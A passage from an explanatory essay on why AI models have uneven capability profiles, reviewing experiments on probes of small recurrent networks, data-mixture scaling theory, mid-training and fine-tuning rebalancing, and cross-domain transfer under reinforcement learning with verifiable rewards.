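Tsiokos used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity, to find out what the networks had learned. Before training, a probe could read the first slot's total on 26% to 37% of boards, and the other totals about as often. After training, it could read the first total on 97% to 98% of boards but the others on only 5% to 10%. A more flexible probe could still read the other totals on 38% of boards, down from about 60%, so training had not erased them completely. In another version of the task, where any of the five slots could matter, a linear probe could read all five totals on 88% to 95% of boards.

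This is how training on an outcome can produce an uneven profile. A person who can add up the weights in the first slot can also add up those in the third. The networks became good at representing the first total because the prediction depended on it, but training did not reward doing the same for the other totals.

Training can also favour a feature that predicts the outcome for the wrong reason. The Yale Review describes a network that was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers were common in pictures of malignant lesions. Such a network could do well on similar pictures but badly in a clinic that photographs every lesion with a ruler.

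On ordinary sequences of boards, the predictions of Tsiokos's networks were on average more than forty times closer to the true odds than those of a predictor that knew the current board perfectly but ignored the earlier ones. On some specially constructed sequences, however, the networks put about a quarter of the probability on the wrong outcomes. This is the same error as having the switch in the wrong position, and it is worse than ignoring the earlier boards.

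The training data contained few long runs, which may explain some of these failures. A middling total has a one-in-four chance on each board, so a run of eight occurs only once in about 65,000 tries, and the networks got little training in remembering the switch for that long. In a later round of experiments, Tsiokos added long runs to the training data. Errors on long runs shrank, although other parts of the training had changed too. Still, none of the nine networks in that round that were given only the records passed all the tests.

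Coverage is a poor explanation for another kind of failure, in which a network treats a board as if its total were in the wrong category. Three networks made this error on 58, 328 and 87 of the 24,435 possible boards. Of these 473 errors, 433 were on boards with totals at or right next to a cutoff between categories, and the rest were just below one. Each network had trained on about five million freshly drawn sequences, so it would have encountered nearly all of these boards many times. Adding more boards at the cutoffs did not reliably fix the problem.

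Tsiokos then changed how the networks received the totals and what they trained on. The table shows how many boards each version misread in three runs.

| What the network received | Misread boards in each run |
|---|---|
| Records only | 58, 328, 87 |
| Records only, but trained on the true odds instead of actual outcomes | 2, 1, 149 |
| Records, with extra training to output the totals, which didn't feed into the prediction | 331, 725, 637 |
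| The same, with those outputs fed into the prediction | 117, 43, 39 |
| Records and exact totals, as fractions | 317, 121, 10 |
| Records and exact totals, with a separate input for each possible value | 0, 0, 2 |

Giving the network exact totals, with a separate input for each possible value, almost eliminated the misreadings. Giving it the same information as fractions left up to 317 misreadings. Tsiokos suggests, but did not test, that fractions are harder to use because the network has to separate two very close numbers.

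Even with the exact totals supplied, only one of the three networks in the last row passed all the tests. The other two narrowly missed, with errors of 0.0207 and 0.0228 on tests that allowed 0.02, much smaller than the earlier errors of about 0.25. In the version of the task where any slot could matter, no network passed even with exact totals, and Tsiokos has not found out why.

The experiment also shows that a network can lose an ability it already has. Tsiokos took a network that computed the totals perfectly and trained it further on the prediction alone. After one update, it was completely right on only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test cases in the three runs. With updates a tenth of the usual size, it was still right on 1,554, 1,468 and 1,553. When Tsiokos stopped the prediction training from changing this part of the network, it remained perfect.

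These are very small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers in today's chatbots, and they were trained on an artificial task. The runs also differ widely. Training on the true odds nearly eliminated the misreadings in two runs but increased them from 87 to 149 in the third. Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way. The results do show that a network can have weak spots even where it has had plenty of examples, so a developer who fills every gap in the data may still end up with an uneven model.

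### Where the training updates go

Another theory, proposed by Shu and Wei (2026) in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, is that abilities become uneven because training updates improve some more than others. Each update changes the model's weights in a direction that reduces its overall error, known as the loss. The same change might improve the model's arithmetic a lot and its planning very little.

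They give each ability *i* a score Cᵢ that depends on the weights. If g is the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the loss increases fastest) and ∇Cᵢ is the direction in which the score increases fastest, the ability's share of what they call optimisation energy is

Eᵢ = |∇Cᵢ · g| / Σⱼ |∇Cⱼ · g|

The vertical bars mean the sign is ignored, and the sum includes all abilities. Shu and Wei measure unevenness as the variance of the improvements in the different scores during training.

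Their central claim is that unequal shares of energy lead to unequal improvement. This is close to true by definition, because for a small update the product ∇Cᵢ · g determines both an ability's share and how much its score changes.

They also present a theorem meant to guarantee a minimum amount of unevenness, which depends on how unequally the total energy is divided among abilities. The proof has a gap because it requires every unit of energy to produce about the same improvement, while the stated assumptions allow the improvement per unit to vary. For example, arithmetic might get one unit and planning two, but arithmetic might get its unit at a stage of training when each unit has twice the effect. Both scores would then rise by the same amount despite the unequal shares. Their assumptions do support the extreme case, in which an ability that gets almost none of the energy improves very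 little while one that gets nearly all of it improves a lot.

The theory is more useful for thinking about which abilities training neglects. If the loss mostly rewards predicting the next few words, an ability that matters mainly over long stretches gets weak updates. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is extremely bad at telling what the user wanted, which is at least consistent with this explanation. That is one commentator's impression, and rewards that favour easily checked tasks could produce the same result.

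In Shu and Wei's account, training one ability helps another if the changes that improve the two abilities point in similar directions, and harms it if they point in opposite directions. Unevenness should be worst when updates concentrate on a few abilities that have little in common with the rest. Tsiokos's network that lost its perfect totals after one update looks like a case of harm, but Tsiokos did not establish that conflicting directions were the cause.

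Several of the theory's predictions could be tested. Unequal shares early in training should predict an uneven profile later better than the model's size does. Making a model larger without broadening what it trains on should improve it but leave much of the relative unevenness. Adding a separate training objective for a neglected ability, such as planning, should make that ability develop faster. Penalising unequal shares should make the profile more even but reduce performance somewhat. Testing these predictions would require choosing a list of abilities to measure, and Shu and Wei acknowledge that there is no single correct list.

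### Do models generalise worse than people?

The Yale Review quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, as saying in autumn 2025 that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He called this broader problem "a very fundamental thing" and argued that it has no easy fixes.

His claim is compatible with the idea of coverage, because coverage affects where the weak spots are and the ability to generalise affects how much each missing example matters. A person who has learned to solve difficult 15-puzzles doesn't need practice with boards that are one move from the solution. If Bhatia's model had generalised in the same way, the gap in its training data would have been harmless.

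The model did generalise in another sense, since it solved nearly all of the random boards it had never seen. It failed to apply what it had learned to an unusual kind of input. The comparison with people is also a little unfair, because this model started with no knowledge, while even a six-year-old has years of experience with objects and goals. But a lack of background knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because large language models train on far more text than anyone could read and still became less accurate when an arithmetic problem mentioned a few small kiwis.

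Sutskever's claim describes a difference between models and people but doesn't explain it. The writer gwern asks a closely related question about why people seem to learn from a tiny fraction of the data that neural networks need. gwern finds none of the many explanations so far satisfactory.

Mitchell's explanation is that language models lack much of what drives human learning. People are curious, act on the world to see what happens, and care about the consequences. A language model has no body or desires and learns by passively predicting text. She argues that most AI researchers have treated bodies, drives and engagement with the world as irrelevant to intelligence. In her view, models' strange errors show that any internal picture they have of the world is unlike ours. She also quotes a stronger claim by Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote in 2022 that a system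 trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence.

Strange errors are good evidence that models differ from people, but much weaker evidence that models make them because they lack a body. Tsiokos's networks stopped making nearly all of their misreadings when they received the totals in a more convenient form, so fixing those errors didn't require a body. Mitchell's explanation could still hold for large models, whose failures involve much more knowledge of the physical and social world.

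Her point about actively seeking information is easier to connect with these experiments. A child playing with a 15 puzzle can slide one tile out of place on a finished board and then put it back, which gives practice that a million random boards didn't provide. A program without a body or feelings could also choose its own practice, and might fill gaps its developers hadn't noticed.

But that might not work. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned largely by playing against itself. According to *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games*, the same training method fails on a category of games that includes Nim, in which two players take turns removing matchsticks. A program that plays itself can generate as many games as its developers' computing budget allows, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain why it fails at such an easy game.

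## Does rebalancing the training data close the gaps?

A developer who finds that a model is weak in one domain can train it on more data from that domain. But the training budget is limited, so this leaves less training for the other domains. Whether rebalancing makes the model's capabilities more even depends on how much the weak domain gains and how much the strong ones lose.

### How domains compete for a model's capacity

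Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer a theory of this exchange. They treat knowledge as a long list of separate skills and assume that a model of a given size can learn only a limited number of them (its capacity). In each domain, skill frequencies follow a power law, so a few skills are common and most are rare. The k-th most common skill occurs with frequency proportional to k^(−α), where α is greater than 1. All domains share the most common skills, such as basic grammar, but each has rare skills of its own.

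If a model learns the x most common skills in a domain, its remaining loss comes from the rarer ones:

L = c · x^(−b)

Here b is α − 1, and c is the loss from lacking a needed skill. Training divides the capacity between domains to minimize the total loss, with each domain's loss weighted by its share of the data. A domain with a larger share therefore gets more capacity, and the others get less.

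A simplified case with invented numbers shows what evenness costs in this theory. Suppose a model can learn 300 skills from two domains, A and B, that have no skills in common. With x skills in A and y in B, its losses are 1/x and 4/y, so a missing skill costs four times as much in B. If the domains have shares w_A and w_B of the data, training minimises

w_A/x + 4·w_B/y, where x + y = 300

At the minimum, moving a little capacity from one domain to the other gains as much as it loses, so w_A/x² = 4·w_B/y², which gives y/x = 2·√(w_B/w_A).

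With equal shares of the data, the model learns 100 skills in A and 200 in B. Its losses are 0.010 and 0.020, for an average of 0.015. To make the two losses equal, the model must learn four times as many skills in B as in A, or 240 and 60, which requires giving B 80% of the data and A 20%. Both losses are then 0.0167. The average is 11% higher than before because A's loss has risen by 0.0067 while B's has fallen by only 0.0033.

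In this version of the theory, the best share of training data for each domain equals the weight the developer gives that domain. If the developer cares equally about both domains, equal shares therefore minimise the average loss. But Dai and Zheng point out that, in practice, the best training mixture often differs considerably from the mixture of tasks the developer cares about.

They therefore add a second source of error. A model may have room for a skill but learn it badly from too few examples. For a domain with share w of D training tokens, this error adds A·(D·w)^(−a) to the loss, where A and a depend on how hard the domain is to learn. The best mixture then gives hard domains a larger share of tokens than their importance alone would justify.

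The table below extends the example by adding an error of 0.001/w_A in domain A and 0.004/w_B in domain B. These numbers are also invented.

| Shares of A and B | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average | Loss in A with extra error | Loss in B with extra error | Average with extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 0.0150 | 0.0120 | 0.0280 | 0.0200 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.0115 | 0.0188 | 0.0151 | 0.0140 | 0.0254 | 0.0197 |
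| 20% and 80% | 0.0167 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 | 0.0217 | 0.0217 | 0.0217 |

With the extra error, moving from equal shares to a 40/60 split narrows the gap between the domains from 0.016 to about 0.011 and slightly lowers the average loss. If a hard domain has been getting too little data, some rebalancing can therefore narrow the gap without raising the average loss. Beyond the mixture with the lowest average loss, narrowing the gap further raises that average.

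A larger model doesn't remove the need to choose. If the capacity in the first version of the example doubles to 600, both losses halve, and B's loss is still twice A's. This resembles Gans's result that more data shrinks errors but leaves their relative differences unchanged. If B also had a smaller b, meaning its skills become rare more slowly, its loss would fall more slowly than A's as the model grew, and the ratio of B's loss to A's would increase.

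Dai and Zheng tested the theory on 64 models, each with a billion parameters (adjustable weights), that other researchers had trained on different mixtures of 17 domains. They fitted their formula to some of the models and predicted the losses of the rest with an average error of 1.5%. The best rival formula had an error of 2.2%, despite having 595 adjustable numbers to their formula's 85. In another test, they used results from models with 122 million parameters to choose a mixture for a model with a billion. That model reached the same loss as one trained on a mixture chosen with a rival formula, which had been fitted to models of many sizes, including a billion parameters.

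This is good evidence that the formula can predict loss in small models. However, lower loss in a domain doesn't guarantee a proportionate improvement on its tasks. The good fit also doesn't show that domains have separate rare skills, because Dai and Zheng found that their formula stayed accurate on artificial data even when domains shared up to 40% of those skills.

### Should a mixture serve the average or the weakest domain?

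Most methods for choosing a data mixture don't aim for even performance across domains. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao et al., 2026) surveys a family of methods that train small models on several mixtures, fit a formula to their losses, and pick the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. These methods will leave a large gap between domains if closing it would raise the overall loss.

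DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023, is designed instead to improve performance in the domain where the model does worst. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the method trains a small model and measures how much its loss in each domain exceeds that of a reference model thought to perform well. Domains where this excess loss is high get more weight in the next round of training, and the average of the weights over all rounds becomes the data mixture for the full-size model.

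DoReMi uses excess loss because raw losses aren't comparable across kinds of text. Some text is harder to predict however good the model is, so favoring the text with the highest loss could fill most of the training data with text that no model can predict well.

But a model can have a low excess loss in every domain and still be uneven, because the reference model may be uneven itself. In the first version of the example above, suppose the reference model has the same capacity as the new model and was trained on equal shares. With equal shares, the new model's excess loss would be zero in both domains. Moving data from A to B would only create an excess in A, so minimising the worst excess loss would keep the shares equal and leave B's loss at twice A's. Minimising the worst raw loss would instead give 20% of the data to A and 80% to B. To make a model's profile more like a person's, a developer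 would need a human reference, which these methods don't use.

Developers of multilingual models have a simpler way to help small domains. They raise each language's natural share p to the power 1/T and rescale the results so they add up to 100%. A higher T brings the shares closer together. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of XLM-R, a multilingual model, used a T of 3.33. If there were only two languages and one made up 1% of the text, this would raise its share to about 20%.

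Giving the smaller language a larger share of the training mixture repeats its existing text without adding new examples, so coverage doesn't necessarily improve. If the model trains on as many tokens as the whole collection contains, it sees each text in that language about 20 times. It may then memorise the texts rather than learn the language, so another method, UniMax, limits the number of repetitions.

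Developers of recent commercial models put effort into their data mixtures, but it's unclear from these models how much this helps. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models, each trained on more than 30 trillion tokens. For the second, Laguna XS.2, Poolside added a tool called AutoMixer and reduced the repetition of small, high-quality datasets by rephrasing their contents. But it also changed the attention layers, the training schedule and the filters for web pages, and the first model is nearly seven times as large. Because of these other differences, comparing the two models' scores can't isolate the new mixture's effect on any domain.

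### What happens when only the mixture changes?

Xu and Zheng (2026), in *Everything in Moderation*, isolated the effect of the data mixture by holding the rest of the training constant. They started from Qwen3-8B-Base, Alibaba's open eight-billion-parameter model, and gave it about 1.5 billion tokens of mid-training. Part of the text was the same in every run, and the rest was logic problems from five domains in varying proportions. They tried 24 mixtures and trained each with five random seeds to measure how much the results varied by chance.

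The domains are ciphers, made-up mathematical operations, formal logic, counterfactual reasoning and constraint puzzles. They come from KOR-Bench, a test where each problem explains unfamiliar rules that the model has to apply. The model was already very uneven across them before mid-training, scoring 83.6% on counterfactual reasoning and 3.6% on puzzles.

The next table shows how each domain's score after mid-training depended on that domain's own share of the mixture. It covers the 24 mixtures and six more that Xu and Zheng set aside to test their predictions.

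| Domain | Share below 10% | Share of 10% to 40% | Share above 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | 43.8% | 51.0% | 42.2% |
| Operations | 51.9% | 74.7% | 50.4% |
| Logic | 39.6% | 58.1% | 40.0% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 57.5% | 81.2% | 78.2% |
| Puzzles | 6.1% | 13.1% | 10.5% |

Every domain did best with a moderate share of the training data. The evidence is weaker for large shares because each domain exceeded 40% in only one to five mixtures. Still, the pattern is unlikely to be pure chance. When Xu and Zheng shuffled the scores among the mixtures, the fitted curves peaked at a moderate share in all five domains only about 1% of the time.

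Capacity competition can explain why a model does poorly on a domain when its share of the training data is small, but not when that share is large. In Dai and Zheng's theory, a domain's loss can only fall as its share grows. Yet the model scored 15.4% on puzzles when trained on a mixture where they made up 34% of the problems, and 5.3% when trained on one where they made up 60%. The training data may have had too little variety, or solving puzzles may depend on skills that the model learns better from other domains. Xu and Zheng did not test these explanations.

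The best share for each domain ranged from about 10% for ciphers to 35% for puzzles, but these figures don't amount to a recipe for the whole mixture. Changing one share always changes at least one other, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of any share in isolation. Xu and Zheng added 12 more mixtures and still couldn't identify one that was best for all five domains. When they repeated part of the experiment on a model half the size, moderate shares again did best, but the exact best shares changed. The best share for counterfactual reasoning fell from 26% to 8.5%, although scores in that domain hardly depended on its share in the smaller model.

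Scores at first fell sharply in domains that were left out altogether. After mid-training on a mixture that was mostly ciphers and had no operations or counterfactual reasoning problems, the model's score fell from 60.4% to 33.2% on operations and from 83.6% to 45.6% on counterfactual reasoning. The missing problems may not have been the main cause, because the counterfactual reasoning score fell even further, to 29.2%, when the model instead trained on educational web text with none of the five domains' problems.

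### More even, or better on average?

Xu and Zheng took three of the mixtures through the full process of mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and a short stage of reinforcement learning. One was the mixture dominated by ciphers, and another gave each domain 20%. They designed the third from their fitted curves, giving puzzles and counterfactual reasoning about 30% each and the other domains 10% to 16%. For comparison, they also trained a model without mid-training.

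The last two columns of this table were calculated from their domain scores.

| Mid-training mixture | Average score | Best domain | Worst domain | Range, in points | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 88.8% | 22.8% | 66.0 | 24.1 |
| Mostly ciphers | 65.9% | 92.8% | 20.8% | 72.0 | 26.0 |
| Balanced | 66.1% | 85.6% | 27.6% | 58.0 | 21.3 |
| Designed from the curves | 69.6% | 94.0% | 26.7% | 67.3 | 24.0 |

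The model trained on the balanced mixture had the most even scores, and the model trained on the designed mixture had the highest average. Both did worst on puzzles, scoring 27.6% and 26.7% respectively. The balanced model had a narrower range mainly because its best score was 8.4 points lower. Most users would prefer the designed-mixture model, which was about as good at puzzles and much better at logic and counterfactual reasoning, though worse at ciphers.

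Compared with no mid-training, the balanced mixture raised the score for puzzles, the weakest domain, by 4.8 points. This accounts for more than half of the reduction in the range, and the other 3.2 points came from a lower best score. Mid-training on the designed mixture raised the puzzle score by 3.9 points but the best score by 5.2, so the range grew slightly.

Some of these differences are unreliable. Individual domain scores had standard deviations of 1.3 to 3.5 points across seeds, so the difference between ranges of 66.0 and 67.3 could easily be due to chance. The balanced model's advantage is larger, but most of it appeared during reinforcement learning, the last stage. Before that, after fine-tuning, its range was 65.2 points, compared with 68.8 without mid-training. The reinforcement learning stage was short, and Xu and Zheng found that longer versions gave unstable results. They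 don't claim that any difference in a single domain is statistically significant, and the designed mixture's lead in average score was only borderline significant.

The ranges are also in raw percentage points, which don't account for how hard each domain is for people, and people may find constraint puzzles hardest too. Computing the jaggedness index would require human scores on the same problems. The comparison between mixtures is still fair because every model was given the same tests.

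Making a model larger appears to raise its average score more than it narrows the gaps between domains. Xu and Zheng also tested Alibaba's base models, which had not had the extra training. The average score rose from 22.8% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 60.7% for the one with 32 billion. The gap between the best and worst domains fell only from 80.8 to 74.4 points, even though the best domain had little room left to improve. Base models often have trouble answering in the required format, so some of this gap may disappear with ordinary fine-tuning.

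### Can fine-tuning repair a gap later?

A developer who discovers a gap after mid-training would rather try supervised fine-tuning, which takes much less compute, than repeat mid-training. But fine-tuning may come too late to close the gap. Xu and Zheng cite Qin and colleagues, who argue in *daVinci-LLM* (2026) that pretraining sets limits on a model's abilities that later stages can't easily exceed.

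To test whether fine-tuning could compensate for an unbalanced mid-training mixture, the researchers gave more fine-tuning data to the domains with less mid-training data. If a domain had made up M% of the mixture, its share of the fine-tuning data was proportional to 60 − M, or zero if M was 60 or more. For example, when ciphers dominated the mixture, the fine-tuning data included no ciphers and was 28% operations, 28% counterfactual reasoning, 23% logic, and 21% puzzles.

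Rebalancing the training data raised 116 of the 120 domain scores across the 24 mixtures, with an average gain of 4.32 points over all 120. But it hardly changed the gaps between domains. Five domains give ten pairs per model, or 240 pairs in all, and none of those gaps narrowed by five points or more. By a more lenient measure, which uses the ratio of the two scores instead of their difference, 30 gaps narrowed by at least 10%.

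Targeting the data made little difference. When Xu and Zheng used the same amount of fine-tuning data for every domain, all 120 scores rose, by an average of 4.20 points. Again, no gap narrowed by five points, but 32 narrowed under the more lenient measure.

The gaps persisted partly because the strong domains gained the most. With targeted fine-tuning, counterfactual reasoning gained 6.4 points on average and operations 5.7, while puzzles gained only 1.5. If each model's gains had been randomly reassigned among its five domains, about 14 of the gaps would have narrowed by at least five points.

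However, the formula gave extra data to domains with a small share of the mixture, which weren't always the ones with low scores. When puzzles made up 60% of the mixture, the formula gave them no fine-tuning data, even though the model scored only 5.3% on them. The experiment therefore tested whether extra data can compensate for missing data, not whether it helps to focus on the weakest domain. Focusing on puzzles might not have worked anyway, since their score rose by only about 2.4 points even when they got 29% of the fine-tuning data.

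Xu and Zheng then sharpened the compensation by raising each domain's shortfall, 60 − M, to a power before calculating its share of the data. A higher power concentrates the data on the domains with the largest shortfalls, and in the extreme case the domain with the largest shortfall gets all of it. They tried this on six mixtures, which together have 60 pairs of domains.

| Power applied to the shortfall | Average gain, in points | Gaps narrowed by at least 5 points |
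|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original formula) | 4.34 | 0 of 60 |
| 2 | 4.17 | 1 of 60 |
| 4 | 3.65 | 5 of 60 |
| Everything to one domain | 2.26 | 12 of 60 |

Sharper compensation narrowed some gaps but cut the average gain by almost half. Moving from the original formula to a power of 4 narrowed five gaps by at least five points and lowered the average gain by 0.69 points. The last step narrowed seven more gaps by that much but lowered the average gain by another 1.39 points, a larger loss per gap narrowed. The other 48 of the 60 gaps did not narrow by five points, and those that did may still have been large.

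A better formula for dividing the fine-tuning budget might narrow the gaps more. Xu and Zheng estimate from their fitted curves that, for each of 192 of the original 240 gaps, some division of the same budget could narrow the gap by at least five points. But they consider each pair separately, and a division that narrows one gap may widen another.

Other results in the same paper suggest that fine-tuning has a much larger effect. After mid-training on mostly ciphers, the model scored 33.2% on operations. Fine-tuning raised this to 94.0% in the comparison of complete training processes, but only to 41.6% in the experiment on closing gaps, where it used equal amounts of data for every domain. Xu and Zheng describe both rounds of fine-tuning as having the same data mix, total budget and number of passes through the data, and they don't explain the difference in scores.

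The two results support opposite conclusions about whether fine-tuning can repair a poor mixture. After mid-training, the model trained on the balanced mixture averaged almost 20 points higher than the one trained mostly on ciphers. In the comparison of complete training processes, fine-tuning removed this difference, and both models averaged 64.8%. In the other experiment, a difference of about 19 points remained. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the study is weak evidence that fine-tuning can't repair a poor mixture. The finding that the strong domains gained most from fine-tuning is also uncertain, because it comes from the experiment in which fine-tuning had much less effect.

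### Does extra data teach a general ability or patch a gap?

When a developer adds data for a weak domain and the model's score there rises, the model may have acquired a general ability, or only learned to handle the kinds of problem in the new data. The difference matters because users will bring problems that the developer didn't think to include.

Xu and Zheng's main results can't distinguish between these cases, because the models had practised every type of rule on the test. Their program generated new training problems from KOR-Bench's rules, covering all 25 types in each domain. None of the test problems appeared in the training data, so the models couldn't succeed by memorising answers.

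A smaller experiment in the paper tests whether practice on shorter problems helps a model solve longer ones. It uses ProofWriter, a benchmark in which a model has to draw conclusions from stated facts and rules, with problems that require different numbers of steps. Xu and Zheng compared two sets of mid-training data. Three-step problems made up about two thirds of one set, and five-step problems made up about two thirds of the other. Neither set contained any six-step problems. After fine-tuning, the model with more five-step practice scored 4.6 points higher on six-step problems than a model that had only been fine-tuned. The model with more three-step practice scored 0.2 points lower than the model that had only been fine-tuned.

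The extra data therefore helped with problems longer than any it contained, but only when the test closely resembled the training data. Success on the 15 puzzle also depended on this resemblance. The improvement goes beyond memorisation, but it does not amount to a general ability to reason in steps.

Results on CounterBench, another test of counterfactual reasoning, were less encouraging. Xu and Zheng compared two models. One was mid-trained mostly on ciphers and then fine-tuned, while the other had fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but no mid-training. The mid-trained model was no better on any of the four question types and about four points worse on three. This is a weak test of transfer because the mid-training data contained no counterfactual problems and the models also differed in their final training stage.

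Weak evidence suggests that balance helps on unfamiliar tests. Xu and Zheng tested nine mixtures on other benchmarks before fine-tuning, and the balanced one scored highest on both CounterBench and ProofWriter. It did not come first on either version of ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about who lives in which house. Nine mixtures are too few to establish a pattern, and the training data included problems similar to those in ProofWriter and ZebraLogic.

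Dai and Zheng's theory doesn't settle the question either, because it assumes that each rare skill belongs to a single domain. Under that assumption, adding data for a weak domain can improve only that domain, and any capacity it gains must come from another. If real domains share more of their rare skills, extra data for one could also help others, and evening out performance would then require smaller losses elsewhere than the two-domain example suggests.

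For a direct test, a developer could increase a domain's share of the training data but include only 20 of its 25 types of rule, then measure the model's scores on all 25. If scores also rose on the five withheld types, the model would have learned something general from the data. If they rose only on the 20 included types, the developer would have to find and fill every other gap separately.

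## Does reinforcement learning widen the gaps or narrow them?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model only on problems whose answers a program can check. RLVR could improve a model's weak domains along with its strong ones if practice on these problems makes the model better at everything, but it should make the capability profile less even if the practice helps mainly with similar problems.

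A rising average is compatible with three outcomes. Every domain may improve, but the strong ones most, so the gaps widen. The weak domains may catch up, or they may get worse while the strong ones improve.

### How a reward changes a model

A common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe in *Multi-Task GRPO*. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, for example eight. A program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

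Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / s

Here Rᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, R̄ is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable, and it limits how far one update can shift these probabilities. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an A of 1.73 and each wrong one has an A of −0.58. The model becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did in the right answers, without being shown how to solve the problem.

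If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem with probability p produces a useful group of eight with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 99% when p is 50%, but only 8% when p is 1%. A domain where the model almost always fails therefore gets little training, even if a program can check every answer. A domain the model has mastered also gets little training, but it doesn't need any.

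### Karpathy's verifiability argument

In his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*, Karpathy argues that a neural network can become extremely good at tasks it can practise, which requires that it can start a new attempt, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each one. Mathematics and code meet these conditions, and he thinks this is why models improve rapidly at them while creative work, strategy and common sense lag behind. His *2025 LLM Year in Review* adds that models "spike" near checkable domains.

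Clock reading does not fit the argument well. A program can draw millions of clock faces and check every answer, yet the best models were still misreading many of them in 2026. Checkable answers are therefore not enough, and developers must also choose to train on the task. Karpathy has since made the same point. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes him as saying that users are at the mercy of whatever the labs "put into the mix", with the jump in chess ability from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as the example.

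With that addition, the argument is hard to test on commercial models because outsiders can't see the reward data. Experiments on small open models can show how far the benefit of practice extends.

### Does practice in one domain help the others?

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used GRPO to train four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Each copy was trained on 5,000 problems from one domain: mathematics, multiple-choice science, logic problems about people who always lie or always tell the truth, or a mixed set of other puzzles. At the start of training, the model scored about 40% in mathematics, 21% in logic, 10% in science and 2% on puzzles.

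The table shows the scores at the end of training. Its last two columns give the gap between the best and worst domains, calculated from Yang and colleagues' scores.

| Practised domain | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles | Range before, in points | Range after, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 19.6% | 30.3% | 5.9% | 39 | 60 |
| Science | 62.6% | 36.9% | 25.9% | 3.9% | 40 | 59 |
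| Logic | 60.6% | 21.5% | 97.7% | 6.2% | 34 | 91 |
| Puzzles | 58.4% | 29.2% | 32.9% | 29.0% | 38 | 29 |

Reinforcement learning raised the scores in all four domains, whichever one the model was trained on. Training on mathematics, science or logic widened the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because the score for puzzles, the weakest domain, rose by less than 4 points each time. Training on puzzles narrowed the gap, raising the puzzle score by 27 points and the other three scores by 13 to 19 points.

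The gains are probably inflated. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so a model that scores 10% is doing worse than guessing, probably because the grader can't read its answers. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested the same untrained model and got 71.6% on the same mathematics test and 43.4% on GPQA's Diamond set. Much of the apparent transfer in Yang and colleagues' experiment may therefore come from the model learning the expected answer format. The differences between the four copies are more trustworthy because all four started from the same low baseline.

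Cheng, Hao and colleagues (*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, 2025) took more precautions against this problem. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, with each run using 3,000 checkable problems from one of six domains. They continued each run until its scores levelled off, by which time the model should have learned the format. The larger model, which follows instructions better before reinforcement learning, showed much the same pattern as the smaller one.

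Training in other domains improved the models' performance in mathematics, code and science, while logic, simulation (predicting what a program will output) and questions about tables improved mostly with training in their own domain. Scores on easy tests of mathematics and code rose with training in other domains, but scores on the harder AIME and LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, rose much less.

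All six domains have checkable answers, so checkability can't explain why only three benefited from training on the others. Cheng and colleagues suspect the models had encountered much more mathematics, code and science in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning brings out this knowledge whatever the training problems are. Yang and colleagues suggest the same for their results. Neither group measured what the pretraining data contained. If they are right, RLVR tends to amplify unevenness from pretraining.

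Another test by Cheng and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave many attempts at each problem to models trained on all six domains and to the untrained base models. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, so training had mainly made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. On zebra puzzles, the kind in ZebraLogic, both trained models solved problems that the base models could not in the same number of attempts, so training in this weak domain seems to have taught them something new.

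Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, found larger transfer in a smaller model. Reasoning Gym is a library of more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. After Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct practised on algorithmic tasks, its algebra score rose from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. The paper reports these gains as 29.1% and 22.3%, but both are in percentage points. In relative terms, the geometry score grew 28-fold, mostly because it started near zero.

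This still did not make the profile more even. Algorithmic practice raised scores in all three categories in which Stojanovski and colleagues tested that model, but the gap between the best and worst categories stayed at about 29 points. Other kinds of practice widened the gap: algebra from 23 to 42 points, games from 23 to 41, and logic from 11 to 21. Scores in some weak categories also fell. For example, the score on ARC puzzles dropped from 6.5% to 4.2% after algebra practice, though a difference that small may be chance.

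Transfer may also depend on the model family. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models on algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points on MATH, an established benchmark, but Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 1.1. Most experiments in this area use Qwen models.

### What does a model lose while it practises?

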